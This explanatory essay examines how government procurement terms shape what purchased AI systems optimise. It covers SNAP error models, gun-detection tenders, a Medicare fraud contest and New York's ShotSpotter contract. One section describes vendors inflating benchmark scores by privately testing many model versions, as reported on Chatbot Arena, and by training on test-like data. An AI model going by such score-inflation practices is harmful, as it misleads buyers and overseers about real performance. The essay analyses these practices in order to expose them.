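# How government procurement contracts shape the objectives of purchased AI systems

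## From a public need to a model's objective

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers, now including much of the artificial intelligence (AI) that public bodies use. In 2023, US Senator Gary Peters said that over half of federal agencies' AI tools came from commercial vendors. Local governments depend on vendors at least as heavily. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities had no capacity to build AI themselves.

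The company that supplies a system (the vendor) therefore makes many of the choices that determine what the system does, and it makes them while trying to win a tender, satisfy a contract and get paid. The system's effective objective is whatever the vendor builds and tunes it to do to meet those goals. This may differ from what the public body (the buyer) intended.

Suppose an agency that pays food benefits wants to make fewer wrong payments, so it sets out to buy a model that picks out the cases most likely to contain one. Several American states are now doing this for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps). Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in such tools, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, and SAS (2026), a software company, has announced that Nevada chose it for the work. SNAP's national payment error rate, which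 counts both underpayments and overpayments, was 10.62 percent in fiscal 2025. Most of the errors are unintentional.

Under a recent federal law, most states with an error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that Michigan, at 9.89 percent, is spending $37.5 million to bring its rate down and could face a federal charge of $300 million in fiscal 2028. A buyer like this one therefore has a financial incentive to lower its error rate before any vendor is involved. The agency in the rest of this example is a composite, with invented caseload figures.

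### The stages of a purchase

Programme staff are supposed to define the need. In the example, they might write "reduce payment errors", and it matters a good deal whether they mean overpayments, underpayments or both. Staff often have help with this definition. *AI and Procurement* (Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) points out that vendors or consultants may frame the need for an agency short of technical staff, and may even create the perception of a need. A vendor whose product scores claimants for fraud has an obvious reason to describe payment errors as a fraud problem.

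The agency then turns the need into a request for proposals (RFP), which states its requirements and how it will score the bids. Procurement and IT staff can use the RFP to define what counts as an error, which cases the model must cover and what evidence of performance a bidder must supply, or they can leave all of that open. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) encourages US federal agencies to specify the outcomes they want and avoid over-prescribing how the work is done. When an agency buys a model this way, the vendor makes more of the design decisions and the choice of outcome measure matters more.

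Scoring the bids falls to a panel of staff. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the team, then met to pick three for a live demonstration. Neither of those two criteria touches on the errors that the software makes. (How points steer what vendors build is a subject in itself.)

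When a contract is awarded, lawyers and contracting officers on both sides settle its price, length and enforceable duties, often starting from standard agreements. The cities in the study had to sign before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall. Several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated, but only after the system was running and harms had surfaced. Even then, the parties seldom renegotiated.

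If the contract provides for an acceptance test, the test determines whether the delivered system is good enough to pay for. Its value depends largely on who supplies the test data. The Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies to run independent evaluations on data that the agencies define and the vendor cannot see. City staff had less evidence to judge by, because their vendors reported results on proprietary datasets, which made comparison difficult. One privacy specialist wondered how anyone in her department would know whether a vendor's R-squared (a measure of statistical fit) was good.

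The contract also sets the payment terms, but these influence the vendor for as long as the contract runs. A flat licence fee gives the vendor little reason to change the model after the agency accepts it, while a share of the money recovered encourages the vendor to keep adjusting it. Federal agencies that add performance incentives must consider whether the metrics track the outcomes they care about.

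The buyer can revisit all of this at renewal. The federal guidance suggests deciding in advance what would justify retiring a system, such as worse performance or higher cost. The threat of retiring it is weaker if the agency cannot take its data and models to a competitor.

Much government AI never goes through these stages. According to Johnson and colleagues, cities acquire most of it through purchasing cards, free subscriptions, donations or another government's existing contract, often with no RFP and sometimes with no negotiation. When there is no negotiation, the vendor's standard terms become the contract.

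### Where the objective sits in the system

The model the agency is buying uses the facts of a case, such as household size and reported wages, to estimate the probability that the payment is wrong. The meaning of that estimate and its consequences for a family depend on the label, the loss function, the threshold and the procedure staff follow when using the model.

The label, or target variable, is the outcome that engineers train the model to predict. People roughly agree on what counts as spam, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) observes, but "wrong payment" is less clear. The label could be "a caseworker later corrected this payment", "a caseworker later corrected this payment by more than $50", or the dollar amount of the correction. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes a close parallel in tax audits.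 Black and colleagues compared a model predicting the dollars misreported with one predicting whether the misreporting exceeded a set amount, and the two selected very different people for audit.

The loss function converts each bad prediction into a penalty during training, and the training procedure adjusts the model until the total penalty is as small as it can make it. For a yes/no label *y* (1 if the payment was wrong, 0 if it was right) and a predicted probability *p*, a common choice is

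loss = −[ *w* · *y* · log *p* + (1 − *y*) · log(1 − *p*) ]

where *w* is the extra weight on payments that were wrong. With *w* = 1 the predictions estimate ordinary probabilities. With *w* = 5, a case whose true chance of error is one in ten comes out at about 0.36. Engineers have good reasons to use such weights when errors are rare, but a buyer who does not know *w* will misread the scores.

The threshold is the estimated probability above which the system flags a case, here for review by a caseworker. Suppose that wrongly flagging a correct payment (a false positive) costs *F*, in staff time and a family's delayed benefit, and that failing to flag a wrong payment (a false negative) costs *M*. Flagging a case with probability *p* of error then costs (1 − *p*) · *F* on average, while leaving it alone costs *p* · *M*. Flagging is the cheaper course whenever *p* is above

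*t* = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If the agency puts the cost of a false positive at $100 and that of a false negative at $400, the threshold should be 0.2. A vendor that bears no cost for false positives would set *F* to zero if it counted only its own costs. The formula would then give a threshold of zero, and the system would flag everybody.

Some thresholds are not based on any such calculation. *Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) discusses Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software, which police departments used to help identify suspects. Its default confidence threshold was 80 percent, although Amazon's documentation recommended 99 percent or above for many law enforcement uses. When researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union ran photos of members of Congress through it at the default setting, it wrongly matched 28 of them with people in an arrest database.

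Staff procedure determines who looks at a flag, how long they have, and what they must do to overrule it. If judges must justify on the record any departure from a risk score, deferring to the score is easier, because departing from it takes time and they take the blame if the person released offends again. In the benefits agency, a false positive does much more harm if payment stops until somebody reviews the case than if the agency pays first and checks later, even with the same model and threshold.

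The vendor usually makes several of these choices without the buyer. Mulligan and Bamberger write that agencies most often have no input into thresholds or the balance between false positives and false negatives. They rely partly on public records requests that Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman made about six algorithmic programmes at 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction supplied its algorithm along with details of its development, and most had no record of what problem the model was meant to address or what would count as success. That evidence is from 2018, but the city interviews from 2023 and 2024 suggest the same pattern, with vendors frequently citing intellectual property to avoid answering basic questions in an RFP.

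When the vendor makes these choices depends on the product. An off-the-shelf model comes with a label, loss function and default threshold already chosen. A vendor that builds or adapts a model for the benefits agency needs the agency's case files, which it will normally get only after the contract is signed. It therefore chooses the label, loss and threshold after the evaluators have scored the bids, when it already knows the acceptance test and payment terms. Even a finished system can change. Some vendors added AI features under existing contracts and refused to let cities opt out.

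### Counting the errors

Suppose the agency runs the model on 1,000 cases, of which 100 contain a wrong payment.

| | Payment wrong | Payment correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 30 (false negatives) | 820 (true negatives) | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of true cases in the population examined, is 10 percent. Recall, the share of true cases that the system flags, is 70 out of 100, or 70 percent. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are true, is 70 out of 150, or 47 percent. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the system gets right, is 89 percent, slightly lower than the 90 percent that a system would score by flagging nobody.

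If the vendor lowers the threshold, the same model flags 300 cases and catches 90 of the wrong payments. Recall rises to 90 percent and precision falls to 30 percent. The agency finds 20 more wrong payments but also opens 130 more files on people whose payments were right. Whether that is a good trade is a policy question, and setting a minimum level of detection in the contract settles it in advance.

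Precision also changes with the base rate, even if the model and threshold stay the same. Suppose the system still catches 70 percent of wrong payments and still flags about 9 percent of correct ones. If only 10 payments in 1,000 are wrong, it produces 7 true positives and 88 false ones, a precision of 7 percent. On a vendor's test file in which half the payments are wrong, its precision would be 89 percent, and a bidder could truthfully quote that figure. Autio, Cummings and colleagues (2023) note in *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* that there is no common legal standard for how much error is acceptable, which leaves each agency to set its own.

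### Aim, measure and optimised target

The aim, the measure and the optimised target are distinct. The aim is what the buyer wants, in this case correct payments to the people entitled to them. The measure is what the contract counts. The optimised target is what training and tuning push the model towards.

A measure can improve without the agency getting closer to its aim. A payment error rate, for example, covers only payments. If the agency demands more documents, some entitled families will give up, and the rate may fall because cases that are hard to get right, such as those with irregular wages, have dropped out. Kevin Thompson, the head of an investment firm quoted by Blake, expects that stricter verification could cut state spending by making benefits harder to get even for people who qualify. This is an outside commentator's prediction, not a finding about any state.

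The measure in a contract can differ from the target a model is trained on even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the contract measures dollars of error removed, but the engineers train the model on a yes/no label for whether a case contains an error. The model then ranks a case with a 60 percent chance of a $30 error above one with a 10 percent chance of a $900 error, although the expected errors are $18 and $90. Teams often have to make this kind of substitution because of the data available. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes a commercial project to find better sales leads for car dealers. The team first defined a good lead by dealers' decisions, but it had too little data on those decisions and used credit scores instead, with a cut-off of 500.

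Whatever a contract measures, the target a system optimises can differ from the buyer's aim. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several groceries that served mostly Muslim East African communities, relying on a system that searched food-stamp card transactions for signs of fraud by shops. The department wanted to find fraud, but the system picked out unusual shopping, such as large purchases minutes apart and totals in even dollars. A reporter, Florangela Davila, found ordinary explanations for these patterns. Women shopped together in twos and threes, customers ordered meat by the dollar, and a family might buy a whole goat to freeze.

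*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) argues, however, that a model trained on a proxy can lead to better decisions than one trained on the outcome of interest, particularly when data on that outcome are scarce. A mismatch between the aim and the model's target is therefore a reason to check the results before rejecting the design.

### What else shapes a system

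Law, professional norms and vendors' wider business interests also shape purchased AI systems. Whatever the payment formula, federal agencies must include privacy terms in their AI contracts, along with minimum risk practices for systems that significantly affect people's rights or access to services. In the SNAP case, the pressure to lower the error rate comes from a statute, so states would face it even if they built every model themselves. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues that her organisation's "privacy lens" led her to ask vendors about consent and the sources of their training data, while staff in cities without privacy or surveillance policies were noticeably more favourable toward policing technology. A vendor that sells one product to many agencies also has a reputation to protect, and perhaps little reason to retune the product for any single buyer.

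Some design choices come from the modelling technique. PredPol, a predictive policing product that dozens of US police departments adopted off the shelf, used a model from seismology that treats crimes like earthquakes followed by aftershocks. Mulligan and Bamberger criticise this use of the model at length, but the terms of any one department's contract do not explain it well.

A claim that a contract shaped a system therefore needs evidence about that particular contract, beyond an awkward incentive in its wording. The vendor must have been free to choose otherwise, and there should be some evidence that the contract term affected its choice, such as a threshold that moved when the payment rules changed, or a different configuration of the same product for a buyer with different terms.

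## How points in a tender steer what vendors build

The scoring rule in an RFP, which turns each bid's price and quality into points, is usually the first part of a purchase that a vendor can design for. Economists call such a tender a scoring auction. American highway departments run a simple version called A+B bidding. A is the contractor's price, B is the number of days the work will take multiplied by what a day of roadworks costs drivers, and the lowest total wins. If the department puts that daily cost at $10,000, even a contractor who doesn't care about drivers gains by shortening the schedule, as long as each day saved costs less than $10,000 in overtime and extra crews.

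### How bidders choose quality

Asker and Cantillon (2008), in *Properties of scoring auctions*, report that 38 states were using A+B bidding on large projects by 2003, and they work out how bidders behave under such rules in general. Write the score as

score = *V*(*q*) − *p*

where *p* is the price, *q* is the quality offered and *V*(*q*) is the money value of the points that this quality earns. A vendor that needs a score of *s* to win can charge *p* = *V*(*q*) − *s*. If supplying the quality costs *c*(*q*), then

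profit = *V*(*q*) − *c*(*q*) − *s*

The score to beat, *s*, is only subtracted at the end, so it doesn't affect which quality is best. The vendor picks the quality that maximizes the value of the points minus the cost, then cuts its price as far as competition requires. A tougher rival therefore changes the price but not the design. The weights also affect who wins, because the vendor with the largest gap between the value of its points and its cost can afford to offer the highest score.

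This separation of design from price holds only if every dollar off the price is worth the same number of points and the buyer sticks to the announced rule. Public buyers mostly have to stick to it because the call for tenders legally binds them. European Union directives of 2004 also required them to publish the weight of each criterion in advance when judging bids on more than price.

The economist Yeon-Koo Che showed in 1993 that, under some conditions on costs, a buyer does better by rewarding quality at less than its true value to the buyer. A vendor with a cost advantage keeps part of that advantage as profit, and the advantage grows with the quality the buyer asks for. When the buyer rewards quality less, it saves more from the vendor's smaller profit than it loses from the lower quality.

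Suppose a buyer values each unit of quality at $12,000, and two vendors can supply *q* units at costs of *q*²/2 and *q*² thousand dollars. The buyer does not know which vendor has the lower costs. The winner has to match the best score its rival could offer.

| | Rule credits $12,000 a unit | Rule credits $8,000 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Units of quality supplied | 12 | 8 |
| Value to the buyer | $144,000 | $96,000 |
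| Price paid | $108,000 | $48,000 |
| Winner's profit | $36,000 | $16,000 |
| Buyer's net gain | $36,000 | $48,000 |

The buyer gets a worse product but is $12,000 better off, so a low weight on quality is not in itself a mistake. But Che's argument is about how much quality to buy overall, and it doesn't justify a score that omits an attribute the buyer cares about.

Purchases with several attributes are more complicated, because a vendor may be able to supply one attribute at low cost and another only at high cost. No rule of this simple form is then optimal, but Asker and Cantillon (2010) found that scoring auctions often come close to optimal and do better than bargaining with suppliers.

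### Detection against false alarms

A school district that buys software to look for guns in camera footage wants it to catch guns and ignore everything else. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes a false alarm at a Baltimore high school, where four teenagers were waiting for a ride home after football practice.

Say the district's RFP offers up to 30 points for detection and up to 5 for avoiding false alarms, and that a point is worth the same as $10,000 off the price. Let *d* and *a* be the improvements a vendor makes on the two attributes, each running from 0 (the product as it stands) to 1 (the best achievable). Improving both costs the vendor $200,000 × (*d*² + *a*²), so early gains are cheap and later ones expensive. The vendor then maximises

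300,000·*d* + 50,000·*a* − 200,000·(*d*² + *a*²)

The vendor improves detection until the next small gain costs as much as the points it earns are worth, at 300,000 = 400,000·*d*, or *d* = 0.75. The same calculation for false alarms gives *a* = 0.125. The vendor therefore splits its effort six to one, the same ratio as the points. It spends $112,500 on detection and $3,125 on avoiding false alarms, a more unequal split, because costs rise with the square of the improvement. If the RFP gave no points for avoiding false alarms, *a* would be zero, however much a false alarm might cost the school.

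A vendor's priorities depend on how hard each attribute is to improve, as well as on the weights. The six-to-one split assumes that the two attributes are equally hard to improve. If reducing false alarms took a quarter as much effort, the vendor would choose *a* = 0.5, and the ratio would fall to three to two.

The example also presents the vendor favorably by treating the two attributes as separate. With almost no engineering work, the vendor could lower the threshold to improve one and worsen the other. Because false alarms don't affect the score, the vendor would lose no points for delivering a system that was worse on false alarms than the one it started with.

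### What carried points in practice

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, published a full set of scoring weights for an AI fraud-detection contest in 2025. The contest was a research challenge, not a purchase, but the agency told entrants to watch for future requests for proposals on similar work. CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2026) describes how an outside panel scored written proposals for explainable models that would find suspicious patterns in Medicare claims.

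| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Relevance and impact | 20% |
| Innovation and technical merit | 20% |
| Explainability and interpretability | 20% |
| Feasibility and implementation potential | 20% |
| Clarity and quality of submission | 20% |

Neither measured detection nor false alarms had a separate weight. Panel members could consider likely accuracy under technical merit, but the entrants had not yet run anything on the contest data, so they could offer only descriptions and promises. Clear writing counted for as much as technical merit. CMS cut 259 proposals to ten at this stage, eliminating 96 percent of the entrants based on their written proposals.

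About half of the proposals used SHAP or LIME, two methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction, and 53 percent used rules-based explanations. This is weak evidence that points steer design, because the call asked for explainable models and entrants would have offered some explanation however many points explainability carried.

The ten finalists then analyzed real claims from a random 5 percent of Medicare beneficiaries and submitted a summary of their own findings. The timeline in CMS's *Crushing Fraud Chili Cook-Off Competition* (2025) gave them about a month. The report gives no weights for this stage and no false positive rates. The panel may have had little choice, since claims files do not record which claims were fraudulent.

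Milliman, an actuarial firm, won. In its summary, Milliman identified $870 million in payments to the most anomalous 0.5 percent of providers, which it scaled up to $17.4 billion in "potential financial exposure" for all of traditional Medicare. That figure counts everything Medicare paid those providers, including payments for honest claims, so a model that flagged large, blameless billers would also produce a high total. Milliman also noted that its model had flagged providers the Department of Justice was already investigating. This is better evidence that the model detects fraud, but CMS does not report how many such providers it found or missed.

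Buyers of gun-detection software have asked more directly about performance. Michigan State University had bidders present their systems to its police staff and listed what it expected to see. For detection, it noted that leading systems often reach 95 to 99 percent on clearly visible weapons. It also asked bidders to minimise false alarms but gave no figure.

In 2026, Kansas issued a request for proposals that required software to detect at least 90 percent of visible, unholstered guns with no more than 5 percent false positives (The Sentinel, 2026). Unlike points, minimums like these give a vendor no reward for exceeding them. Asker and Cantillon prove that a buyer does strictly better with a scoring auction than by taking the cheapest bid that meets a minimum standard.

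ZeroEyes, a leading supplier of gun-detection software, told the radio station KCUR that its false-alert rate was not a number "that we put out there". The Sentinel questions how the company's software could then meet the Kansas requirement. But a company can withhold a figure from reporters and still give it to a buyer. The state can enforce its limit only if somebody measures the rate, and the result will depend on the footage used.

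### Benchmarks and demonstrations

A buyer that distrusts written promises can award points for test results instead. Test results are better evidence, but the vendor generally chooses which version of its product to submit, and that choice alone can inflate the score.

A vendor might have ten versions of a model, all truly 90 percent accurate, and test each on a fresh set of 225 cases. The scores will vary by chance around 90 percent, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 225) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. If the vendor submits the version with the highest score, that score will therefore be about 93 percent, but the model will still be right 90 percent of the time when the agency uses it.

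| Equal versions tried | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |

An honest rival with a single version that is truly 92 percent accurate would lose to this vendor about two times in three.

Something like the last row of the table happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models in which visitors vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

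To test the effect of chance, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The gap was well within the margin of error, but a company allowed to discard the lower score would have gained those places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 38 points apart.

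Many of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the result from the identical copies is hard to attribute to bias. The simulations are less useful because the paper puts the gain from private testing at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

Real versions of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the overstatement. If the scores of any two versions have correlation *ρ*, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this correlation in a family of closely related language models and got 0.46 when they resampled individual test questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. With those values, the 3.1 points in the ten-version example would fall to 2.3 or 0.9. By their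 calculation, a claim based on the best of 27 related versions needs the same statistical allowance as one based on the best of 5 to 19 independent versions.

Besides selecting among models, vendors can train one to do better on the test. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on a test made of similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while other tasks benefited little. Because the gains were concentrated in what the test rewards, this is the closest evidence here to what the scoring-auction theory predicts.

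An RFP that gives points for a published ranking has the same faults as chatbot leaderboards. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases on another leaderboard in which one model ranked directly above the next. In 391 of them, the data did not support the higher model's lead, even before accounting for private selection. Points for ranking one place higher would mostly have rewarded chance. A buyer can avoid the selection problem by running the system once on test cases it has withheld from vendors, because each vendor must then choose its version before seeing the score.

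A live demonstration can show that software recognises a visible gun, but it reveals little about false alarms, which build up over months of ordinary footage. *Just 1 company appears to meet requirements in several states* (Lieb and Hanna, 2024) describes how ZeroEyes showed its software to a Kansas House committee in February 2024, along with real surveillance photos in which it had spotted guns. If a system raises one false alarm for every 1,000 hours of video, an hour's demonstration on ten cameras has a 99 percent chance of showing none. The same system would raise about five a day, before any human review, in a district with 500 cameras running ten hours a day.

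Outside test reports can help only if the vendor has not shaped them. In 2022, Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners, advertised a "fully independent" review of its product. IPVM, a firm that tests security equipment, used a records request to find out how the review was produced. According to Louisville Public Media (2023), Evolv had paid for the review, and its executives had chosen the scoring criteria and edited 14 drafts, removing many findings. Any school that gave points for that review was judging Evolv partly by criteria Evolv had chosen.

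### Specifications written around one product

Vendors can also influence a purchase before anyone scores a bid. In March 2023, the chief of staff of the Louisville school system emailed an Evolv sales representative to ask for material to help her write a proposal to the school board, including talking points on how Evolv's scanners differ from metal detectors, according to records published by Louisville Public Media (2023).

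In 2024, the Kansas legislature passed a budget item that offered schools up to $5 million in grants, partly for gun-detection software. To qualify, a product had to have a patent, a federal designation as anti-terrorism technology and customers in at least 30 states, among other things. Lieb and Hanna found that only ZeroEyes met all the criteria. One legislator had at first proposed naming the company in the bill. The final version removed the name but kept the criteria, which the Salina Post (2024) traced to the company's website and its presentation to the House committee.

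The Kansas Register's *Message from the Governor Regarding House Substitute for Senate Bill 387* (2024) reproduces the full list, which sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on false alarms. The software had to recognise at least 300 subclassifications of firearm and 2,000 "permutations", which measures the variety of guns covered rather than the software's accuracy. The vendor also had to run a constantly staffed operations centre. This requirement bears on false alarms because at ZeroEyes the staff check each alert before it reaches a school.

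A rival could have halved its false alarms and still failed to qualify. Omnilert, which sells a similar monitoring service, had customers in hundreds of schools but not in 30 states. It had applied for a patent and the federal designation but had received neither. Under such criteria, a company in Omnilert's position gains more from hiring lawyers and salespeople than from improving its model, and a company that already qualifies does not need to change anything.

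Kristey Williams, who chaired the committee, defended the Kansas provision by arguing that children's safety could not wait for a normal bidding process, and said she saw no alternative to the product. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company was paying legislators to write it into bills and said legislators were making sure they got "a vetted technology". Federal designation and a long list of customers are some evidence that a product is dependable, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a competitor's. Requiring that a product already be in use in 30 states also shuts out newer products without testing them.

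Jason Stoddard, a school safety director in Maryland, called AI weapons detection "absolutely wonderful" but doubted that it was the priority for 95 percent of American schools. Schools could not spend the money reserved for it on door locks or security staff.

Governor Laura Kelly vetoed the provision in May 2024, objecting that it would turn the grant programme into "a no-bid contract". Missouri's governor vetoed a similar $2.5 million item because it appeared "to describe a specific vendor's platform", StateScoop reported. But Michigan and Utah enacted laws, and Florida and Iowa passed bills, under which ZeroEyes also seemed to be the only company that qualified, according to Lieb and Hanna.

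Iowa's bill gave other companies until July 2025 to obtain the federal designation. The state later issued an RFP, *Autonomous Gun and Incident Detection & Alerting Software*. ZeroEyes faced competition from IntelliSee, which submitted *State of Iowa Gun & Incident Detection Software RFP-185-2528-2026*. A specification that fits one company when legislators write it may fit several by the time the state buys, at least where rivals can meet the criteria by applying for a credential.

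### When the weights matter little

In Asker and Cantillon's model, vendors adjust quality for each contract, but a vendor that sells one product to many agencies has little reason to do so. If 99 customers assign 5 points to false alarms and one assigns 30, the average is 5.25. A vendor that designs for the average would raise *a* in the earlier example only from 0.125 to about 0.131.

The weights can still decide which finished product the buyer gets. Suppose product X scores 0.9 on detection and 0.4 on avoiding false alarms, while product Y scores 0.8 and 0.9. At the same price, X wins by 29 points to 28.5 under the rule that gives 30 points to detection and 5 to avoiding false alarms. If the buyer instead splits the 35 points 20 and 15, Y wins by 29.5 to 24, with no change to either product. Over time, buyers who share priorities could push the whole market toward those priorities. A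 vendor may also be willing to adjust a threshold for one customer even if it would never retrain the model.

For purchased AI, the evidence does not yet confirm the theory. The CMS contest and the gun-detection tenders show what buyers asked for, but they do not show any vendor redesigning a product because the points changed.

Weights also have less effect on what a vendor builds when the buyer is unlikely to check what was promised. The theory treats quality as contractible, meaning that the buyer can hold the winner to its bid. In the earlier example, a promise of top-level detection earns the vendor points worth $300,000. If the contract charges $500,000 for a complete failure to deliver the promised improvement, and proportionately less for a partial one, but the buyer has only a one-in-five chance of checking, the expected penalty for a complete failure is $100,000. The vendor therefore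 promises the maximum, a level of 1, but improves detection only until the next gain costs more than the penalty it avoids. That happens where 100,000 = 400,000·*d*, so the vendor builds a level of 0.25.

More checking would change what this vendor builds, but raising the weight on detection from 30 points to 40 would not. Each increase in the chance of a check raises *d*, and once that chance passes three in five, the vendor loses more by breaking its promise than it gains in points by making it. The vendor then promises 0.75 and delivers it. An Italian utility's experiment with rating its suppliers provides field evidence on how much such checking can change.

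## Contracts that require a minimum level of detection

A buyer can write a minimum level of detection into the contract, check it every month and charge the vendor for falling short, instead of offering points for good detection. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) does this with ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire through more than 2,000 sensors across about 90 square miles of the city. When the software picks up a possible gunshot, an employee of the vendor, SoundThinking, reviews the recording, ideally within a minute, and decides whether to alert the police. Reviewers dismiss most recordings as other sounds.

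According to the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, since March 2022 the NYPD's contract has required ShotSpotter to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire in its coverage areas and locate it to within 25 metres. If the system scores below 90 percent in a borough for at least two months of a quarter, the NYPD gets a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The credit is about 15 percent of the borough's fees for the quarter, whether the system scored 89 percent or 50 percent.

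### How New York calculates the score

The score for each month is

score = *P* / (*P* + *M* + *N*)

where *P* is the number of alerts published to the police, *M* is the number of confirmed shootings that the sensors did not pick up, and *N* is the number that they did pick up but the software or a reviewer dismissed. The audit calls only the last group false negatives, although both are false negatives in the ordinary sense.

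The formula resembles recall, but recall has only true cases on the top line. Here every alert counts as soon as the vendor's own reviewer sends it, whereas a missed shooting counts only if the police learn of it and tell the vendor. If *m* stands for all the misses (*M* + *N*), one more alert raises the score by

*m* / [(*P* + *m*) · (*P* + *m* + 1)]

Sending an alert raises the score whenever the system has missed at least one shooting, and it raises the score by the same amount whether the sound was a gunshot or a firecracker. So when a reviewer is unsure about a sound, sending the alert can only help the score, while dismissing it risks a false negative.

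The system passes if it sends at least nine alerts for every miss. In 2022, Manhattan was the only borough where it had trouble meeting that standard.

| Manhattan, 2022 | Alerts | Misses | Score | Alerts needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 149 | 21 | 88% | 189 |
| May | 145 | 12 | 92% | 108 |
| June | 133 | 21 | 86% | 189 |
| July | 95 | 18 | 84% | 162 |
| August | 153 | 17 | 90% | 153 |
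| September | 146 | 19 | 88% | 171 |
| October | 125 | 13 | 91% | 117 |
| November | 115 | 9 | 93% | 81 |
| December | 143 | 18 | 89% | 162 |

In December the sensors missed 10 shootings and the software or reviewers dismissed 8 more. The score would have reached 90 percent with another 19 alerts of any kind, or with two of the 18 missed shootings detected, since 145 out of 161 is just over 90 percent. Detecting a shooting therefore raises the score about nine times as much as a false alarm does, but only if the police would otherwise have reported the shooting as missed. Detecting gunfire that nobody else notices helps the vendor's score no more than a false alarm.

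December's shortfall cost SoundThinking nothing because the system had met the required minimum in October and November. The NYPD deducted credits for the second and third quarters, when the system fell short in two months out of three.

A passing score is also weak evidence of high recall. In June 2023 the system sent 940 alerts across the city, of which the police confirmed 122 as shootings, and it scored above 90 percent in every borough. With that many alerts, it could have missed up to 104 confirmed shootings and still passed, in which case it would have caught only 122 of 226, or 54 percent. The true figure may have been far higher.

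### What the police found on arrival

The auditors compared the alerts with the NYPD's record of what officers found. In the eight months they sampled in 2022 and 2023, the police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings.

| Outcome, June 2023 | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |
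| Total | 940 | 100% |

Officers spent about 427 hours that month on alerts they did not confirm, or twice that if two officers went to each. The auditors worked this out by matching two sets of records by hand because the NYPD does not track it.

An unconfirmed alert may still be a real shot. The police confirm a shooting when they find a gun, ballistic evidence or video, or when there is a victim, a witness, an arrest or a 911 call. A bullet fired into the air may produce none of these. The search is also difficult, because a 25-metre radius covers nearly 2,000 square metres of street, yards and rooftops. The system's precision in June was between 13 percent, if none of the unconfirmed alerts was a real shot, and 95 percent, if all of them were.

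Other evidence narrows this range only a little. In Sacramento, which also uses ShotSpotter, about 11 percent of alerts in 2024 had a matching call from the public, according to the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025). The low share could mean that much gunfire goes unreported, as the police there believe, or that many of the alerts were false. In New York, 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings had a 911 call, a much higher share, partly because a call is one way to confirm a shooting.

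Brooklyn Defender Services, a public defenders' office that wants the city to drop its gunshot detection system, obtained NYPD records of 75,266 alerts from March 2015 to August 2024. The police had confirmed 16.57 percent of them. Around the Fourth of July, alerts rose by 200 to 250 percent and the confirmation rate fell, which suggests that the system mistakes many fireworks for gunfire. Some people do fire guns to celebrate, but they are unlikely to account for the whole rise.

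The NYPD rejects confirmed shootings as a measure of performance. It told the auditors that later investigation may confirm an alert that officers could not, although it keeps no record of how often this happens. It also said it was open to a better standard but that the auditors had not proposed one. The auditors replied that the department could count later confirmations. That seems right, and doing so would answer much of the department's objection.

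### The renewal and the charge of over-reporting

The auditors recommended that the NYPD not renew the contract in December 2024 without a fuller evaluation. The NYPD disagreed, arguing that a lapse could endanger the public, and went ahead with the renewal. In February 2025 the Comptroller, Brad Lander, declined to register it for procedural reasons. The two sides had added an option for a fourth year, which the city's rules did not allow, and the NYPD had not obtained the required legal approvals. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) states that the audit played no part in the decision. It also repeats the charge that the contract gives the company a significant incentive to over-report and no penalty for false positives.

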